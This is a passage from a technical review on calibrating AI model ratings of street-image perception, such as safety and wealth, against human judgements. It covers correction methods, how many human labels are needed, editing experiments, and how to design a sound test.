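A stronger combination of captions and classifier scored 44% higher on the 49 training images in cross-validation, but its correlation with the Huddersfield ratings was 0.250, no better than before. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that some shared external limit held both systems back. Their own figures point to a different explanation. The two systems' predictions correlated with each other at only 0.155, so an equal-weight average of the two would correlate with the human ratings at about

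(0.262 + 0.250) / √(2 × (1 + 0.155)) ≈ 0.34.

Each system had therefore picked up information the other lacked, and neither had reached a limit. The higher benchmark score may reflect cues that mattered only in those 49 images, which came from another country and a different kind of camera. It may also be partly luck, since the team used very few images to choose among many combinations.

### Reading the fitted weights

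In *UrbanAlign*, some features that predict people's choices well have negative regression weights. The table compares each feature's average weight for "wealthy" with how often that feature alone predicted the street that people chose.

| Feature | Picks the wealthier street | Average weight | Standard deviation of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Façade quality | 71.2% | −0.92 | 1.66 |
| Street cleanliness | 71.2% | 1.36 | 1.32 |
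| Pavement condition | 71.2% | −1.07 | 2.39 |
| Upkeep of planting | 69.2% | 1.72 | 2.00 |
| Infrastructure condition | 67.3% | −1.86 | 2.07 |
| Lighting quality | 67.3% | 0.24 | 1.46 |
| Vehicle quality | 65.4% | −1.04 | 1.76 |
| Building modernity | 61.5% | 2.31 | 2.68 |

Building modernity is the worst single predictor but has the largest weight. Correlated features can produce such mismatches even without noise. Suppose people judge wealth by cleanliness c and pavement condition p, and slightly dislike bright paint b:

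rating = c + p − 0.2b.

Suppose also that the model gives higher façade scores to clean, well-paved and brightly painted streets, so that its façade score is f = c + p + b. If c, p and b are independent and vary equally, f is the best single predictor of the rating, with a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.70 for c or p alone. But replacing b with f − c − p gives

rating = 1.2c + 1.2p − 0.2f.

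The façade weight is negative because, among streets with equal cleanliness and pavement scores, a higher façade score means only more bright paint.

Noise makes the signs of the weights even less reliable. If the other seven features account for 90% of the variation in façade quality, its weight in an ordinary regression has ten times the variance it would have if the features were uncorrelated. Ridge regression reduces this variance, but UrbanAlign by default fits eight weights to only 20 pairs. For seven of the eight features, the standard deviation of the weight is larger than its average. If the weights follow a bell curve, façade quality has a negative weight in about seven pairs out of ten and a positive weight in the rest.

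*UrbanAlign* interprets such reversals as a response to context. For one city-centre pair, it suggests that vehicle quality has a negative weight because expensive cars there may indicate commercial rather than residential wealth. But either sign is easy to explain after the fact. Refitting the weights on random resamples of the reference pairs would at least show whether the sign is stable.

Even stable weights would be a poor guide for planners. Each weight gives the predicted change when one score rises and the others stay the same, but real repairs rarely change only one score. With the average weights, a renovation that added one point each to façade quality, cleanliness and modernity would raise the predicted rating, despite the negative façade weight. This prediction also relies on comparisons between different streets, and better-kept streets may differ in many ways that a renovation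 wouldn't change.

### Editing one feature of the image

Editing a photograph tests a cue more directly. If an analyst adds trees to a picture of a neglected street, and both people and the model rate the original and edited versions, any difference in how their ratings change comes from how they respond to the trees. This holds only if the edit changes nothing else, and image generators sometimes alter other parts of the picture.

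Zhang and colleagues tested which visual cues affect GPT-4o's ratings. They edited 12 generated street scenes to add more nature, more traffic or more buildings. They also ran each scene through the editor with an instruction to change nothing visible, and subtracted the effect of that control edit. GPT-4o rated the scenes with more nature as more beautiful, lively, safe and wealthy, and as less boring and depressing. It rated the scenes with more traffic as livelier but less beautiful.

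To check whether such effects came from the edited parts of the image, Zhang and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-VL-72B, whose ratings changed in much the same way. They replaced the model's internal values for the most-changed quarter of the image with values from the control version. This shrank the effects more than replacing a random or little-changed quarter did. However, disturbing the values for the prompt text had an even larger effect, and a similar test on a smaller Qwen model did no better than random changes.

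The study has no human ratings of the edited scenes, and people might disagree with GPT-4o about how lively a street looks. In UrbanAlign's test, people chose the street with the higher greenery score as livelier in only 42% of 52 pairs, which could be chance. Having people rate the edited scenes would settle whether added greenery makes a street look livelier to them.

In *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?*, Tang and Law (2026) made smaller edits to 50 photographs from SPECS, the five-city survey by Quintana and colleagues. An image editor changed one thing at a time, and GPT-5.4 rejected edits that looked unrealistic or altered other parts of the scene. An image model trained on Place Pulse safety votes then scored the 177 accepted edits from 0 to 10. The table shows the most common edits and two others relevant to the cues.

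| Edit | Number | Average change in score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repainting a pedestrian crossing | 15 | +0.77 | 0.26 to 1.26 |
| Adding greenery | 32 | +0.65 | 0.24 to 1.07 |
| Repainting lane markings | 30 | +0.49 | 0.05 to 0.93 |
| Cleaning surfaces | 38 | +0.35 | 0.03 to 0.68 |
| Removing litter | 25 | +0.30 | −0.13 to 0.74 |
| Repairing lighting | 8 | −0.23 | −0.60 to 0.17 |
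| Pruning trees | 14 | −0.25 | −0.95 to 0.45 |

Tang and Law suspect that the scoring model has learned a simple rule that more green means safer. Pruning removes leaves but can make a street feel safer by opening up the view, and the estimate of its effect is too uncertain to confirm the rule. The large effect of repainting a crossing is also hard to interpret, because a crossing protects people from traffic, not crime, and Place Pulse voters weren't told which kind of safety to judge. The effects differed by city, averaging more than 0.7 points in San Francisco and Santiago but about zero in Singapore and Abuja. Tang and Law plan to have people compare the original and edited images, which would show whether the edits change people's judgements in the same way as the model's scores.

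### When the cues don't matter

If a predictor's scores match human ratings on new images, a city can use them to map perceived safety, even if they depend on different cues from the ones people use. In the greenery example, the calibrated scores would make a good map of the first city.

This argument holds when the score is used only to describe streets and the test images come from the same places, seasons and cameras as the images the city wants to rate. It fails when those conditions change. The Oakland street in Tan's experiment, for instance, got different scores after its trees lost their leaves and the sky clouded over. An overall test can also hide failures on unusual streets. If only one street in twenty is green but neglected, a model could get every one wrong and still score 95%. The held-out images need to include enough leafy but neglected streets, and enough bare but tidy ones,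 for an analyst to check each group separately.

Calibrated scores that predict people's ratings well can also become inaccurate when someone changes streets to raise the scores. In the first city, planting enough trees to raise greenery by one standard deviation would raise a street's calibrated score by 1.6 points. People's ratings would not change, because people judge upkeep, which the trees don't improve.

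### Optimising a design against the score

Choosing the highest-scoring design from many also favours designs that the model overrates. Suppose the true improvement in people's ratings varies across 100 designs with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the model's error has a standard deviation of 2 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.2 points, and the highest of the 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, an apparent gain of 5.6 points. Only a fifth of the variance in the scores comes from true differences between the designs, so the expected real gain is 1.1 points.

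A least-squares line fitted to human ratings of similar designs would shrink the predicted gain to about 1.1 points, which is right on average, but the same design would still win. A line fitted to ratings of photographs of existing streets might not correct the gain even on average, because an image generator can produce scenes unlike any in the calibration set.

In *From Pixels to Policy*, Elgendy and Mall (2026) compared systems that edit street images to raise a predicted score. Their own system, VIDA-GEO, makes local edits and rejects those that look unrealistic or would remove essential parts of the street. The scores came from image models trained on Place Pulse votes, not from calibrated VLMs, but a correction fitted to the same votes could have the same problem. The table shows the results for "safe", with realism rated by GPT-5.2 and both columns on a 100-point scale.

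| Editing system | Rise in predicted safety | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| VIDA-GEO | 3.8 | 73.5 |
| URSimulator | 15.9 | 50.8 |
| LANCE | 16.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash image editing, one instruction | 24.2 | 61.8 |
| DIFFusion | 33.4 | 35.0 |

DIFFusion raised the predicted score most and produced the least realistic images. In one example, it removed a traffic light. Five experts in urban planning or policy compared its edits with VIDA-GEO's across all six axes. They preferred VIDA-GEO's edits on the intended quality in 61.3% of 150 judgements, while the scoring models favoured them in only 10%. So the experts and the scoring models agreed on at most 49% of the choices.

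This is close to the comparison of human and model responses that the other editing studies lack, but it doesn't isolate a single cue. The experts found VIDA-GEO's images more realistic in 94.7% of judgements, so they may have been reacting to visible distortions in DIFFusion's. The result also varied by axis. They preferred VIDA-GEO's edits for "lively" 84% of the time, but chose DIFFusion's more often than VIDA-GEO's for "less depressing".

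Filtering out unrealistic images helps, but it doesn't replace asking people about the intended quality. In the comparison with DIFFusion, GPT-5.2's ratings matched the experts' majority judgement in 96% of cases for realism but only 52% for the intended quality.

A higher score from the model that guided the design is therefore weak evidence of improvement. *URSimulator* (Hu, Jia and Li, 2024) reports that its redesigns raised "human perception scores" by at least 17%. According to Elgendy and Mall, URSimulator uses model-predicted scores to adjust its instructions to the image generator. If the 17% refers to those scores, it shows that the optimisation worked, but not that people prefer the redesigned streets.

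Choosing walking routes by predicted safety raises a similar problem. On walks of 3 to 6 km in Manchester, the routes that Parkinson and colleagues computed were typically 2.7% longer than the shortest route and had about 13% more of their length on streets classified as low-risk. In Huddersfield, people rated low-risk images 3.38 on average and neutral ones 3.00. If the same holds in Manchester, the average rating along the route would rise by only about 0.05 points on the five-point scale.

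Parkinson and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If many people follow such routes, the streets they avoid become emptier, which can make those streets feel less safe and lower their scores further. They recommend using the scores to find streets that need improvement, not only to steer people away from them.

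## How many human labels are needed, and how to test the result

An analyst may need human ratings to fit the correction, to estimate averages such as a city's perceived safety, and to test the calibrated scores. About 100 ratings per axis are often enough to fit a simple correction, but a useful test can take ten times as many. Most of the evidence for these numbers dates from 2026 and comes from text, such as chatbot answers and summaries. Researchers have barely tested whether they hold for images.

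### Labels for fitting a simple correction

By the rule of thumb given earlier, fitting two numbers to n rated images adds about 2/n of the noise variance to the squared error. That is 6% with 32 images, 2% with 100 and 1% with 200, so extra labels should soon stop helping.

Subasic and colleagues found this levelling-off in their comparison of 17 corrections for text ratings. They set aside 30% of the data for testing and fitted the corrections to the other 70%. For corrections fitted in a single step, using all of that 70% instead of a tenth of it lowered the error by only 4.3%. For corrections updated as labels arrived, stopping after 200 labels gave about the same error as using every label, and stopping after 100 gave about 2% more error.

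The task mattered more than the number of labels. No correction reached the target error on BiGGen Bench, where every item has its own scoring criteria and a single map has to cover many different relationships between judge and human scores. This is a reason to fit each perceptual axis separately for street images. At 100 labels per axis, all six axes would need 600 labels.

Züfle and colleagues recommend fewer labels. They fitted corrections to "anchor sets" of 8, 32 or 128 conversations, then measured how far the judges' score distributions remained from the distribution of human scores.

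| Correction | 8 anchors | 32 anchors | 128 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Mean-and-spread matching, random anchors | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Straight line that minimises the distance, random anchors | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Mean-and-spread matching, optimised anchors | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

They settled on 32 anchors as a compromise between noise and cost. To optimise an anchor set, they drew 1,000 candidate sets and kept the one that worked best for the other judges. That search needs human ratings of far more than 32 conversations, so it suits a public benchmark whose ratings later users can share, not a city that has no ratings yet. The recommendation also concerns only the distribution of scores, not agreement on individual items.

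### Platt scaling or isotonic regression

Platt scaling fits the S-shaped curve introduced earlier, g(x) = 1/(1 + e^−(ax+b)). The parameter a sets how steep the curve is, and b sets where it crosses one half. If people answered yes or no, g(x) is the probability of a yes. For ratings on a scale from L to H, the analyst rescales each human rating to a value t between 0 and 1, chooses a and b to

minimise −Σ [t·log g(x) + (1 − t)·log(1 − g(x))],

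and then stretches the result back with L + (H − L)·g(x). On a scale from 0 to 10 with a = 1 and b = −7, raw scores of 6, 7, 8 and 9 become 2.7, 5.0, 7.3 and 8.8.

Isotonic regression can fit a separate level for every distinct raw score, so it can correct more complicated distortions but can also fit more of the noise. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, calls Platt scaling "the most robust default" and warns that isotonic regression overfits. Dozens of judges voted on which of two texts was better, and Li combined their votes into one probability, calibrated it on half of the labelled pairs and tested it on the other half.

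The warning is reasonable, but this experiment is poor evidence for it. Isotonic regression had a log loss of 0.001 on all four datasets. Log loss is the average of −log of the probability given to the correct answer, and because Li capped probabilities at 0.999, 0.001 is the lowest possible loss. Li attributes this result to memorisation, but memorising one half of the data would raise the loss on the other half. Another flexible correction raised accuracy on one dataset from 74% to 99.9% while barely changing the order of the pairs. Both results would occur if nearly all the labels had the same value, because always predicting that value would then almost always be right.

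Li's results for Platt scaling also conflict. On JudgeBench, the log loss is 0.012 in one table, using about 175 labels, but 1.230 in another, using 150 labels, which is about the same as with no correction.

Other studies disagree about which method is better. Three of them calibrated language models' confidence in their own answers, which is the other sense of calibration. In *Pinocchio* (2026), about 100 labels from a new subject area cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.271 to 0.050 with Platt scaling and to 0.080 with isotonic regression. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports that isotonic regression often gave the larger improvement for answers to mathematics questions, and that 50 labels helped substantially. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the two methods had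 similar errors, but isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, while Platt scaling kept them all.

For human ratings of text, Subasic and colleagues rank isotonic regression 12th and Platt scaling 16th of 17, with median absolute errors of 0.57 and 0.62. Quantile matching came first with 0.53, but its lead over isotonic regression may be partly an artefact of the scoring. They appear to have scored the corrections that update with each label at whichever point did best on the held-out data, an advantage that methods fitted in one step did not have. The final fit was typically 5 to 6% worse than the best point, a difference almost as large as quantile matching's 7% lead over isotonic regression.

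The evidence closest to images comes from *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026), which calibrated scores for art critiques. The table gives the mean absolute error on held-out items, which was 0.454 without a correction.

| Labels used for fitting | S-shaped curve, as in Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.457 | 0.461 |
| 100 | 0.450 | 0.445 |
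| 200 | 0.447 | 0.443 |
| 295 | 0.446 | 0.449 |

With 50 labels, Platt scaling and isotonic regression both gave slightly worse results than no correction. With more labels, both helped a little, and the better method changed with the sample size. Choosing between them matters less here than whether the model's scores have errors that either curve can remove. Platt scaling is safer when a city will rank streets or set a cut-off, because it doesn't create ties. If the human ratings clearly don't follow an S-shaped curve, an analyst can try isotonic regression and compare the two methods on a validation set.

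### Labels for a correction with several inputs

Corrections with several inputs need more labels, and the number depends on how freely the inputs can interact. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, combined the outputs of up to seven judges of text. Their simple corrections averaged the outputs or gave each judge a weight, while a more flexible correction stored a separate prediction for every combination of outputs.

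The simple corrections had lower squared error than the flexible table in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11 of those. The flexible table did better when Zhu and colleagues constructed data in which the right answer depended on six judges jointly, but only once there were enough labels to cover all the combinations. For street scenes, this favours starting with one set of weights for all images and adding local weights only if they help on a validation set.

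Zhu and colleagues suggest setting aside a test set and splitting the other labels 1:2:1 between proposing candidate corrections, fitting them and choosing among them (validation). If 400 labels remain, 200 would go to fitting. The error in choosing the best of C candidates with n validation labels grows roughly with √(log C / n). Going from 10 candidates to 10,000 therefore doubles the error, and it takes four times as many validation labels to offset this.

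### Correcting an average with a small human sample

A city that wants only its average perceived safety doesn't need an accurate score for each street. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a way to combine many model predictions with a small set of human labels and still get a valid confidence interval. A later paper, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), gives the version for an average:

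estimate = λ·M + (H − λ·m).

H is the average human rating in a random sample of images, m is the model's average score for the same images, and M is its average score for all the others. The weight λ sets how much the model's scores count. With λ = 0, the estimate is H alone. With λ = 1, it is M plus the average gap between the human ratings and the model's scores in the sample, H − m, which is the constant shift described earlier.

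Suppose a model rates 10,000 streets 6.8 on average. People rate a random sample of 200 other streets 5.6 on average, and the model rates the same 200 at 6.7. With λ = 1, the estimate is 6.8 + (5.6 − 6.7) = 5.7. Because the sample is random, the model's two averages, M and m, have the same expected value. Their effects therefore cancel on average, and the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however biased the model is.

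The model's scores make the estimate more precise if they correlate with the human ratings. The variance of the estimate is

(variance of y − λx) / n + λ²·s_x² / N,

where y is the human rating, x the raw score, s_x its standard deviation, n the number of images with human ratings and N the number of others. In the example, suppose the human ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the raw scores 1.5, and their correlation is 0.7. The 95% margin of error is then 0.20 points, compared with 0.28 for the 200 human ratings alone. If the correlation is only 0.3, using λ = 1 widens the margin to 0.29, but λ = 0.4 brings it down to 0.26. With many model scores, the best λ is close to r·s_y/s_x, the slope of the least-squares line.

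### How many human reviews a target precision needs

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this kind of calculation into a planning formula. Let n* be the number of human ratings that would give the desired precision without a model, N the total number of items the model rates, and R² the squared correlation between the human ratings and the best prediction of them from the model's scores. Solving Kim's variance equation for the number of human ratings gives

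n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²).

With n* = 200, R² = 0.7 and N = 2,000, the formula gives 65 human ratings instead of 200. Rating more items with the model can reduce this number, but not below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here. The next table applies the formula to 10,000 model ratings, again with n* = 200.

| Correlation with human ratings | R² | Human ratings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 182 |
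| 0.5 | 0.25 | 151 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 103 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 39 |

An analyst can reduce the total number of human ratings a little further by collecting a larger share of them where the model predicts them poorly. In Kim's example with two groups of 500 items, where R² is 0.8 and 0.3, the smallest sufficient sample is 33 ratings from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. Sampling both groups equally would take about 101.

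Planning requires an estimate of R², and a small pilot gives an imprecise one. If the correlation in a pilot of 30 images is 0.7, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.85. For the setting in the table, the number of human ratings needed could then be anywhere from about 60 to 160. Kim recommends planning with a cautiously low value of R².

Researchers disagree about how good a model must be to be worth including. Kim argues that even a modest R² saves some human work. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations with small samples. It recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4, treats a judge below 0.2 as too poor to use, and requires at least 15 human labels. They probably differ because Kim's formula assumes R² is known. In practice, the analyst has to estimate the best weight from the same ratings, and with few labels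 the error in that estimate can cancel a small gain.

The judges in one large test on text were at the weak end of this range. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge set-ups with workers' ratings of AI answers to workplace tasks. The calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings, so by Kim's formula they could reduce the number of human labels needed by at most 8.5%. Accordingly, the gains in precision were small at best. Each answer was rated by only one worker, and noise in those ratings also lowers the share of variance explained.

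### What the corrected average leaves wrong

Prediction-powered inference is usually used to estimate population averages, regression coefficients and trends (*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, 2026). It doesn't correct each image's score. Suppose a model gives two streets a 6, but people rate one 8 and the other 2. Correcting the average from 6 to 5 makes it match the human average, but a score of 5 is still 3 points off for each street.

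The same limit applies to small areas. If an analyst spreads the 200 human ratings in the example over 50 neighbourhoods, each neighbourhood gets only four, and the margin of error for its own correction is about 1.4 points. To get a reliable average for every neighbourhood, the analyst would need far more ratings or would have to assume that the model's error is similar across neighbourhoods.

An analyst also has to correct the exact quantity the city will report. In Lyu and Thompson's test, the ratings from the judge GPT-OSS were only 0.12 points too high on average on a nine-point scale, but the share of answers it rated as acceptable was 17.3 percentage points too high. To correct a share, the analyst codes each rating as 1 for "acceptable" or "safe" and 0 otherwise, then applies the same formula.

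The basic formula also requires a random sample. If the analyst mainly asks people about images on which the model is unsure, the average gap for those images may differ from the gap for the rest. Kim's version allows unequal sampling if the analyst knows each image's chance of selection and weights the image accordingly. Most prediction-powered methods assume that earlier answers don't affect which items people rate next, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), although recent versions relax this assumption.

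A human sample is still needed when a model agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations of tests on raw scores, the risk of a false finding peaked at "almost perfect" agreement for many measures used with numerical ratings. Suppose a model rates redesigned streets 0.3 points too high because it overvalues greenery, while people see no improvement. With 1,000 images from before the redesign, 1,000 from after it and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 0.3 is more than four standard errors, so a significance test on the raw scores would show a clear improvement. Human ratings of a random sample from each set would reveal the difference in bias and let the analyst correct it.

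### Fix the use and the population before testing

The right measure depends on how the city will use the scores. Pairwise accuracy suits a ranking of streets. For a citywide average, the offset between model and human ratings needs to be small. To find the streets that feel most dangerous, the city needs a model that makes few errors at the bottom of the scale. These goals can conflict. Lyu and Thompson found that changing how one fine-tuned judge received its examples and answers improved its ordering of individual answers but worsened its agreement with workers' averages for tasks and occupations.

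The analyst should also write down which streets, seasons, cameras and raters the result must cover, and draw the test images and raters from that population. Making these choices before seeing any results prevents the analyst from picking whichever measure or group looks best.

### Split by image and by city

Each image should belong to either the fitting set or the test set, not both. If the data are split by pair instead, the same image can appear in both sets, and a correction that finds similar reference pairs could then do well by matching the repeated image.

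This rule affects how researchers collect votes. If 20% of images go to the test set and pairs are random, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of pairs have both images in the test set. A test with 1,000 pairs would then need 25,000 pairs in total. Researchers can avoid this waste by assigning images to sets first and collecting votes only on pairs within each set. For existing data such as Place Pulse 2.0, 4% can still be enough. Even "boring", the axis with the fewest comparisons, would have about 4,400 test pairs, most with a single vote.

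If the city to be rated has no human ratings, the test should hold out whole cities. A random split of images puts every city in both the training and test sets, so it doesn't test how well the correction works in a new city. The same applies to raters. Lyu and Thompson kept the tasks and workers in the two sets separate, so that a correction could not benefit from having been fitted to the habits of the workers it was tested on.

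### Keep every use of human ratings inside the split

Calculating TrueSkill ratings from all the votes lets test votes affect the fitting data. In the earlier example, A beat B and then lost to C. If A against B is a fitting pair and C against A is a test pair, the test vote changes the target difference between A and B from 8.8 to 4.4. Calculating the ratings separately within each set prevents this. The same separation applies to other steps that use human ratings, such as choosing example images for a prompt.

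The analyst should choose features, prompts, penalties and confidence thresholds on a validation set, and use the test set once, at the end. *UrbanAlign* appears to have used the test pairs in a search, so readers cannot tell how much of the gain was real.

### Compare simple methods on the same items

A correction should have to beat several simpler alternatives, each of which rules out a different explanation for its success.

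| Alternative | What beating it rules out |
|---|---|
| The raw scores | The model was already this good |
| The same rating for every image, or always the more common answer | The result reflects only the human average or an uneven mix of answers |
| The raw scores with their order reversed, where validation data favour it | The whole gain came from repairing a reversed axis |
| One regression with the same weights for all images | The human labels helped, but the extra complexity didn't |

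In Lyu and Thompson's test, a regression on the words of each answer ordered 64.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 65.8% for the best judge. The regression was trained on 36,649 human ratings, while most of the judges were given few or none. Even so, the small gap shows that high accuracy may be weak evidence that a judge understands the task.

The analyst has to compare all methods on the same items. If one method skips difficult pairs, the analyst should report how many it skipped and its accuracy over all pairs, with half a point for each skipped pair. In Lyu and Thompson's test, one Llama judge ordered only 5.1% of the pairs and was right on 63.1% of those. With half a point for each of the rest, its accuracy over all pairs is 50.7%.

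### How many test pairs are enough

For an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Test pairs | Margin of error at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±13 points |
| 100 | ±9 points |
| 200 | ±6 points |
| 500 | ±4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many pairs. The formula is only approximate for small tests, and Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals when there are fewer than 100 items. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, gives 56% to 81% for 35 correct answers out of 50.

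Testing two methods on the same pairs makes it easier to detect a difference between them. Suppose one is right on 70% of pairs and the other on 75%, and only one of them is right on 20% of pairs. An 80% chance of detecting the 5-point difference requires about 620 shared pairs, or about 1,250 pairs per method if each has its own test set.

Pairs from the same neighbourhood are rarely independent. If a test has m pairs from each neighbourhood and the correlation between their errors is c, the variance of its estimate grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)c. With 20 pairs per neighbourhood and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so 1,000 pairs give about as much information as 510 independent ones. Confidence intervals account for this if they are calculated by resampling whole neighbourhoods, or whole cities when the claim is about new cities. A test on five cities gives only five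 observations of how well a correction transfers, however many pairs it has.

With a fixed number of votes, testing more pairs is usually better than collecting several votes on each. Suppose each person gives the usual answer 80% of the time, and one method matches the usual answer 5 percentage points more often than another. The measured difference shrinks to 3 points against single votes and to 4 points against the majority of three. But single votes allow three times as many pairs, which cuts the standard error by about 40% and more than makes up for the smaller difference. The analyst still needs several votes on some pairs to estimate the noise ceiling.

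### Report each axis and group, and check again after changes

An average over six axes can hide a reversed axis or one that calibration made worse. Results for each axis, city and group of raters need their own intervals, and therefore their own sample sizes. In a test of 1,000 pairs, a group that supplies 50 of them has a margin of error of about 13 points. Six axes and five groups give 30 results, and on average one or two of their 95% intervals will miss the true value by chance. Anyone who finds a surprising result for a single group should therefore check it on new ratings before acting on it.

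A correction applies only to the model, prompt and place for which the analyst fitted it. Tan's scores for the same images and prompt changed over two months, so the analyst should keep a fixed set of images and rescore them regularly. This shows whether the model's output has changed and needs no new human ratings. A new city or kind of image does require new human ratings. If the gaps between human ratings and calibrated scores have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, 100 random images give an 80% chance of detecting a new offset of 0.4 points. That sample is too small to show whether the model still ranks the streets well, which requires another test of the size described above.
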